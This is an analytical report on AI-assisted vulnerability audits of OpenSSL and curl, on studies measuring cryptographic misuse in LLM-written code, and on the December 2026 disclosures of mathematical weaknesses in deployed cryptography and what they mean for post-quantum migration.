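The main account of an AI audit of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. It reports that the company's AI system found three of the four vulnerabilities OpenSSL announced in autumn 2025, including a memory error in code that unwraps encrypted keys. The "12 of 12" in the title refers to a later set of vulnerabilities.

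OpenSSL's maintainers decide which reports receive a CVE number, so these counts do not depend only on AISLE's judgment. But AISLE's 12 of 12 includes only the flaws that OpenSSL published, so it does not mean that AISLE's recall was 100%.

### curl after two empty scans

curl is a program and library for transferring data. It is not a cryptographic library, but it calls OpenSSL, wolfSSL and others to set up TLS connections, and many applications leave certificate checks to it. By May 2026, its maintainers had used AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security to scan the code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimated on daniel.haxx.se that these scans had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

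On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find anything more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on curl. A day later, Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0" and "Aisle: 29" (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Six of the 29 reports became CVEs, all low severity. They were among the ten vulnerabilities that curl (2026) announced with version 8.22.0 on September 2.

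Four of AISLE's six concern TLS, and three of those four involve decisions about which certificates or keys to trust:

| Flaw | Area |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-80229: memory error in the OpenSSL provider code | TLS |
| CVE-2026-80230: key pinning bypass with OpenSSL | TLS, key trust |
| CVE-2026-80231: connection reuse despite different trust settings | TLS, certificate trust |
| CVE-2026-82208: cached wolfSSL certificates override a callback | TLS, certificate trust |
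| CVE-2026-80255: bypass of a cookie's "secure" setting | Cookies |
| CVE-2026-82209: cookie set for too broad a domain | Cookies |

Pinning means accepting only a particular public key. According to curl's *OpenSSL pinning bypass* (2026), libcurl did not enforce the pin if a program had turned off the ordinary certificate checks and the server presented no certificate. The maintainers add that users would most likely have had to weaken OpenSSL's default security as well. A misuse detector would probably flag such a program for turning off the checks, but its developer might reasonably dismiss the alarm, expecting the pin to identify the server.

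curl's *native CA store conn reuse* (2026) describes the error in trust settings. On Windows and macOS, a program can choose whether to trust the operating system's list of certificate authorities. libcurl could reuse an existing connection after the program had changed that choice, so the new setting did not apply to the connection.

The two empty lists in August clearly did not mean that curl was free of flaws. Suppose a scan has a chance p of finding each of n flaws, independently of the others. It will find none of them with probability

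(1 − p)ⁿ

With six flaws and a 10% chance of finding each, the scan would miss all of them 53% of the time. Repeating it would help only if the runs were independent, but Chaliasos and Pham found that similar runs tend to find the same bugs.

Fort presents the result as a six-to-zero victory over Anthropic and OpenAI. The public record of the empty lists makes it unlikely that AISLE chose the comparison after seeing its own results. But the systems did not have equal time, money or instructions, and curl's developers had already fixed what Mythos found earlier. AISLE's tool had also scanned curl before May and had apparently missed the pinning flaw too, since the flaw affects every version from 7.45.0, released in 2015, to 8.21.0.

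In his weekly email of September 5, 2026, Stenberg mentioned a long queue of reports, most of them from AISLE. The maintainers already knew that some were real vulnerabilities. In early October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for the October 14 release, including one of high severity. It was a memory error in HTTP/2 uploads that could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine, under conditions the maintainers considered very unlikely. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner. If the error was already in the code in August, a different Anthropic tool had missed it weeks earlier.

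The maintainers later recorded a verdict on every vulnerability in a large batch of AI reports. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The maintainers have raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% somewhat. The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg writes that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, and the main difficulty is now the number of detailed reports about minor problems.

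### Comparing audits with rule-based analyzers

None of these accounts compares the AI audit with CryptoGuard, which analyzes Java and could not have run on the same code. CIRCL and bron-crypto are written in Go, and OpenSSL, wolfSSL and curl in C. Go analyzers such as Gosec would be a better comparison for the first two, but they mainly look for unsafe calls and settings. They might flag a weak hash inside CIRCL, but they have no rule for how to split a secret under an AND policy. AI audits are therefore useful partly because they can find flaws outside the analyzers' scope, but these cases do not show which approach finds more API misuse.

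The audits also have no shared test set. Each team chose its own projects, models and budget, and could choose which results to publish. zkSecurity, AISLE and Anthropic all sell the tools or models they describe, so they have a reason to publish successful audits and say less about unsuccessful ones. Fixes and CVEs from independent maintainers are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they do not correct for this selection.

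Two independent audits of the same code could give a rough estimate of how many flaws there are. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two audits found 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 30. Together, the audits would have found 25 of these and missed about five. However, similar models tend to find the same bugs, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Researchers would get a better estimate by comparing an AI audit with a thorough human audit, or by adding known flaws to a private copy of a library and counting how many the agent finds.

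## Implementation flaws against broken mathematics as the source of risk

The flaws that AI audits found in CIRCL, wolfSSL and curl were mistakes in code, and the underlying algorithms were sound. Many security specialists have long argued that this is the usual pattern, because attackers take the easiest route and code fails much more often than well-studied algorithms do. If they are right, AI should affect cryptography mainly through faulty code that models find, write or repair. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 directly challenge this view because they are in the mathematics.

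### The argument that code is the weak point

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA algorithm, said in his Turing Award lecture that "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Ross Anderson had already found in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that most of the cash machine frauds he studied came from implementation errors and bad management, although the banks had prepared for expert codebreakers. In 2013, Bruce Schneier, who had worked with the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), advised readers of The Guardian to "trust the math". He thought the agency relied more on subverting products than on secret mathematical breakthroughs.

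The reasoning is about cost. Guessing a 128-bit AES key takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, but finding a key in source code takes one text search. An attacker who can choose a route pays only for the cheapest:

cost of an attack = min(C_code, C_mathematics, C_people)

Suppose an attacker could steal a company's data for $10,000 through a software flaw or for $1 billion through a mathematical attack. If AI made the mathematical attack a thousand times cheaper, it would still cost $1 million, and the attacker would still use the software flaw.

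Most of the numbers behind the argument come from two older studies. Lazar and colleagues, in *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, dated January 2011 to May 2014. They attributed 83% to programs that misused a library and 17% to the libraries themselves. According to *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, the misuses included hardcoded keys, weak randomness and unsuitable cipher modes. Egele and colleagues (2013) applied six rules to 11,748 Android apps that used cryptography and found that 10,327 (88%) broke at least one.

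The 88% can include false alarms and real misuses that don't affect security, such as an app that badly encrypts a worthless cache, so it doesn't measure how many apps an attacker could break into. To exploit even a real misuse, an attacker has to obtain the encrypted data or get onto the network path.

Data on actual breaches would be better evidence, but the available figures cover much more than cryptographic API misuse. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. This supports the idea that attackers avoid the mathematics, but human error includes stolen passwords and misdirected emails, so the claim is weak evidence about API misuse.

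### Misuse in code that models write

Language models also write code, and three 2026 studies measured how often their cryptographic code contains misuse:

| | Rust study | Java study | CIPHER (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder | GPT-5.5, Llama 3.3 70B | Seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Programs or answers generated | 240 | 23,760 | 15,750 |
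| Who or what judged them | Rule-based analyzer and manual check | CryptoGuard and manual check | GPT-4o |
| Share with a flaw | 57% of programs that compiled | 37% (GPT-5.5) and 59% (Llama) of valid programs, without security advice | 56% to 89%, depending on the model |

The percentages are not comparable, because each study defines a flaw differently. The Rust study shows how much the definition matters. Its researchers asked for 240 programs that encrypt with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, two authenticated ciphers. Only 56 compiled, and the analyzer flagged 32 of those. All 32 used `unwrap()`, a Rust shortcut that stops the program if an operation fails. An attacker who sends a damaged message might crash the program, but could not read anything.

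Only 2 of the 56 programs (3.6%) had a critical flaw. One had a hardcoded key. The other used the same nonce twice, as in this shortened version:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first  = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message)?;
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message_with_header)?;
```

ChaCha20 combines each message with a stream of bytes that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages P₁ and P₂ share both, the stream cancels out:

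C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who knows one message can then read the other, up to the length of the shorter one. In this program both calls encrypt the same text, so the attacker would learn only that the texts match. The repeated nonce could still help the attacker forge messages, since both authentication tags depend on the same one-time key.

The study is small. The researchers generated ten programs for each of 24 combinations of model, cipher and prompt, or 240 in all. They turned off the models' random variation, so some of the ten programs for each combination may be near copies of each other, and the effective sample is probably smaller than 240.

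Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*. They took 12 Java security tasks, such as deriving a key from a password, and described each in three ways. Each of the two models wrote 30 programs for every description under 11 conditions. One author reviewed every valid program before seeing CryptoGuard's findings, then rechecked all the disagreements.

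When the request did not mention security, 373 of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs contained a misuse, as did 569 of Llama's 973. The misuses were concentrated in a few tasks. Neither model's programs for public-key encryption or digital signatures contained a detected misuse. GPT-5.5's misuses were most common in key derivation, key storage and TLS sockets. These tasks involve choices that the request leaves open, such as the iteration count or whether to check the server's name.

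Advice helped, and specific advice helped more than a general instruction:

| Misuse among valid programs | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Added instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Added reference texts and examples (best automatic search) | 5.6% | 25.8% |

In another condition, GPT-5.5 received short descriptions of known misuses and produced none in 1,016 valid programs. But the researchers judged the programs against the same list that the descriptions came from, so the result does not show how the model would handle a misuse outside the list.

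The Java results may overstate misuse in finished software. The prompt called for a complete program in a single class, with a main function for testing, which could encourage a model to hard-code a made-up password. GPT-5.5 also ran with reasoning switched off and had only one attempt, whereas a coding agent in 2026 can compile its program, run an analyzer and fix the problems it finds.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of a request affects how often models write flawed code. It used 150 Python tasks, each in three versions: one with bad advice such as disabling certificate checks, a neutral one that asked for production-ready code, and one that listed good practices. Across all seven models, 76.9% of answers to the version with bad advice had a flaw, compared with 74.2% for the neutral version and 71.7% for the version with good practices. GPT-5.1 Codex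 did worse with good advice (73.7%) than with bad advice (65.3%). The models often avoided the mistake named in the prompt but made a different one.

The high rates partly reflect a broad definition. CIPHER's 58 types of vulnerability include keeping a password in memory too long and hard-coding a signature algorithm, which makes it difficult to replace. Neither flaw alone gives an attacker the plaintext. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate (89.1%), and the much smaller Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had the lowest (56.0%). This may be because larger models write longer programs with more to criticize, but the paper does not test that explanation.

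The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments on 210 answers and found a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. The sample was 1.3% of all 15,750 judged answers. The researchers report it as 9.33%, which is its share of one model's 2,250 answers.

None of these studies gave the same tasks to human programmers, so they cannot show whether AI makes cryptographic code worse. Manolov and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, but that assistant was several generations older than GPT-5.5. The 2026 studies do show that a model can introduce misuse into new code unless someone specifies the secure choices or checks the result. This supports the argument that code is the weak point, at least for code that nobody reviews.

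### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The counter-evidence became public within a few days. In a joint statement on December 2, three US agencies (the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies in their own joint statement on December 5.

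The public record on that day left the most important technical questions open:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind are they? | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Not disclosed |
| How much would an attack cost? | Not disclosed, but the companies see no immediate threat to the public |
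| How and when did the researchers find them? | "In recent months"; methods and exact dates withheld |
| Do they affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |

A large quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms that most of the internet uses today, including RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Computers use these two to agree on a key over an open network and check each other's signatures. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand such an attack, and NIST's new standards for them rely on different mathematical problems.

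Several well-informed people have suggested which algorithms are involved. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects two narrower suggestions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic code for Go, inferred from the NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used curve of that size, was broken.

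These are an inference and a second-hand report, and neither gives the cost of an attack. Schneier himself cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when any attack beats the best one previously known, even if nobody could carry it out. The difference can be enormous. The best publicly known general attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, the square root of the number of possible keys. The lower numbers in this table are invented, and the times assume an attacker who can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second:

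| Operations needed | Time to recover one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹¹⁰ | 41 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 2 weeks |
| 2⁶⁰ | About a second |

Reducing the work needed to break P-256 from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2¹¹⁰ would be a major research result but would not endanger anyone's messages. Reducing it to 2⁸⁰ would make P-256 unsafe against a wealthy government. "No immediate threat" fits the first case better, but the public evidence cannot rule out a more serious improvement that is still impractical for other reasons.

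The evidence that a weakness exists is stronger than the evidence of how severe it is. Both companies reported one, and the US government confirmed the disclosures. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. But outside researchers cannot check it. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) uses Anthropic's findings from July to explain why this matters. Anyone can verify a complete attack, such as the one on the weaker version of HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A theoretical speed-up, such as the one on reduced AES, needs a proof, and experts have to check that the proof's statement matches the real problem.

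News reports from before December 5 can mislead. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is still true if "cracked" means a practical attack, but the article no longer supports the claim that AI has found nothing wrong with the mathematics of deployed cryptography.

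### Why the lattice papers are a separate matter

On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two grid points, appear to be very hard in high dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on related problems.

Many people connected the papers to the NSA's warning because they came out two days before it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers. The papers are about the mathematics behind the new standards, while the undisclosed weaknesses affect cryptography that those standards are meant to replace.

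Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers consider the lattice results interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. NIST assessed the research and said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes the lattice result as a theoretical method that could one day help attackers.

The papers still matter for the larger argument because they show that AI is also producing new mathematics about the problems behind the replacement algorithms. The standards have passed the tests so far, but they are younger than RSA, and researchers broke SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, late in its evaluation. Moving to the new standards reduces the known risk, but an unexpected mathematical advance could still weaken them.

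### Where failures have occurred

The argument that risk comes from implementation flaws rather than broken mathematics combines several claims that need different evidence. The best supported is the historical claim that most known failures have been in code. Lazar and colleagues found that misuse and library flaws accounted for all the vulnerabilities in their sample, and maintainers have since confirmed many more.

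This evidence leaves out some mathematical failures. The CVE catalogue mainly lists flaws in particular products, so a new attack on an algorithm may never receive an entry. An intelligence agency that broke an algorithm would also keep the break secret. Soghoian points out that the last US codebreaking successes documented in detail date from World War II, although the NSA says it employs more mathematicians than any other US organization. So although public records can show that code often fails, they can't show how rarely secret mathematical attacks succeed.

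At least one mathematical attack has also reached real victims. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, used a collision in the hash function MD5 (two different inputs with the same hash) to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Flame's makers had developed their own version of the attack, but cryptographers had published MD5 collisions in 2004. Microsoft could have avoided the forgery by retiring MD5 sooner.

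Flame also shows that what counts as misuse changes as attacks on an algorithm improve. Choosing MD5 for signatures was reasonable in 1995 and a misuse in 2010, although the API call might be identical. If researchers publish a practical attack on P-256, every program that uses P-256 to protect something important will contain a misuse that its developers did not introduce. A rule-based analyzer could find many of these programs with one new rule.

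### Where AI adds most to an attacker's ability

To measure what AI changes, one has to compare what an attacker can do with and without it, and a record of past failures gives little evidence of this. AI adds almost nothing to an attack on a hardcoded key that a text search would find. It adds more when a flaw is spread over several files or depends on a protocol's requirements, because finding such a flaw used to take a specialist hours. An attacker with a good model can check thousands of programs for such flaws.

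The increase in ability could be greater for mathematical attacks. Very few people can find a new weakness in a major algorithm, and they have been hard to hire. If a model can do part of that work, a group with money but no leading cryptographers could try it. The December findings suggest that this is possible, since two companies succeeded within months of each other. The companies have withheld their methods, so it is unclear how much of the work the models did.

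So far, though, ordinary attackers can more easily use models to find flaws in code than in the mathematics. Publicly available models already find software flaws, whereas the mathematical weaknesses came from unreleased models, and the companies have restricted access to the findings. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures may only delay attacks. According to the joint statement, American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and other groups now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. Official guidance can also narrow their search, as Valsorda's inference shows.

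The cheapest-route argument also works well for a typical company, whose systems contain many flaws outside its cryptography, but less well for an attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic and has no access to either end. A bug in the current software does not help decrypt a recording from last year unless it weakened or exposed the keys used then. If no key has leaked, C_code and C_people may be very high, and a mathematical attack could become the cheapest route.

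In the release that Tsai quotes, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The agency calls the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. This is compatible with the statement that there is no immediate and widespread threat, because some information has to stay secret for decades.

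### Which kind of flaw does more harm

A mathematical weakness exposes careful developers as much as careless ones, because it reaches every correct implementation. It also differs from a flaw in code in how people can repair it:

| | Misuse in one program | Flaw in a popular library | Weak public-key algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Users of that program | Users of many programs | Everyone who relies on the algorithm |
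| Repair | Change the program and perhaps its keys or data | Update the library and perhaps replace keys | Replace the algorithm at both ends of a connection |
| Traffic recorded before the repair | Exposed if the misuse weakened the encryption | Exposed if the flaw weakened the encryption or leaked keys | Exposed once an attack is practical, if the algorithm protected the key exchange |

Harm depends on how practical an attack is as well as how many systems it reaches. An attack that needs 2¹¹⁰ operations is impractical even if it applies to every user of an algorithm, while a hardcoded key in a single popular program can expose its users today. A library flaw can also affect almost as many systems as a mathematical one. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL let attackers read the memory of servers across the internet, including keys and passwords, even though OpenSSL's algorithms were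 sound.

For encrypted data, timing can matter more than the number of systems. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until the migration is finished, and z the years until an attack is practical. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs 4 years to migrate, and an attack becomes practical in 15 years. An attacker who records the hospital's traffic today could read it for the last 5 years of the secrecy period. Traffic recorded just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 24, so it would be readable for the last 9 years. If a mathematical discovery made the attack practical in 8 years instead of 15, both would be exposed for 7 more years.

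Digital signatures are less exposed to this problem. If a browser stops accepting an old signature algorithm before anyone can forge its signatures, an attacker who later learns to forge them cannot log in retroactively. Signed documents and software that must remain trustworthy for years are harder to protect, since a forger could backdate a document.

In the worst case, a mathematical weakness does more harm than a misuse because it affects more systems and takes longer to repair. Ordinarily it does not, because most mathematical advances fall well short of a practical attack and attackers can exploit many misuses without any such advance. Which will do more harm in the coming years depends largely on the resources the attack requires, which the companies and governments have not disclosed.

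### Migration can introduce new misuse

Governments have responded to the mathematical risk by asking for large changes to code. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 the NSA told operators of systems that hold classified information to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency also told them to find and remove encryption methods that the government has not approved. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call. ABC News reports that the US and UK cybersecurity authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027.

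NIST has told organizations to speed up their migration and plans to set earlier dates for retiring the older algorithms. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He notes that developers spent years preparing for the year 2000 date change but may have much less time for this migration.

A hurried migration could also create new misuse. Many programs will combine an old and a new key exchange for safety, so that an attacker has to break both:

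key = KDF(K_old ‖ K_new)

Here KDF is a key-derivation function, and ‖ joins the two secrets. If a programmer forgets to include K_new, both sides can still compute the same key, so messages decrypt and the tests pass, but the connection has no post-quantum protection. When both secrets are included, K_old still protects the connection if a bug in the new algorithm's code exposes K_new.

The new algorithms also behave differently from the ones programmers know. If an attacker alters a ciphertext without changing its length, ML-KEM, NIST's main standard for agreeing on keys, returns an unrelated secret that looks normal instead of reporting an error. A program therefore cannot treat the absence of an error as proof that the ciphertext is genuine, and has to confirm in a later step that both sides hold the same key.

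During the migration, many servers will also support both old and new algorithms so that older programs can still connect. If the negotiation of which algorithm to use is badly protected, an attacker could make two up-to-date programs fall back to the old one. CIPHER includes this mistake, called a protocol downgrade, among its vulnerability types.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to replace algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. If a mathematical discovery breaks an algorithm, a program that sets its algorithm in one place is easier to repair than one with hundreds of scattered calls. But an error in that central setting affects every call.

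Language models will probably write some of the new code, and there is little evidence on how well they will do it. The Rust study covered only symmetric encryption, and the Java study used tasks for Java 8, which came out a decade before NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. In the Rust study, 41% of the programs that failed to compile called functions that do not exist. Models may make this mistake more often with new libraries, which have fewer examples to learn from. A compiler catches calls to nonexistent functions, but it would not catch a forgotten K_new.

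CryptoAPI-Bench, MASC and the OWASP Benchmark all predate the final post-quantum standards, so a high score on them does not show that a detector can check code that uses those standards. Rule-based analyzers can help find calls that name RSA or P-256. To judge whether the replacement for such a call is correct, a detector would need to know how the old and new secrets combine, whether both sides confirm the key, and when the program may fall back.
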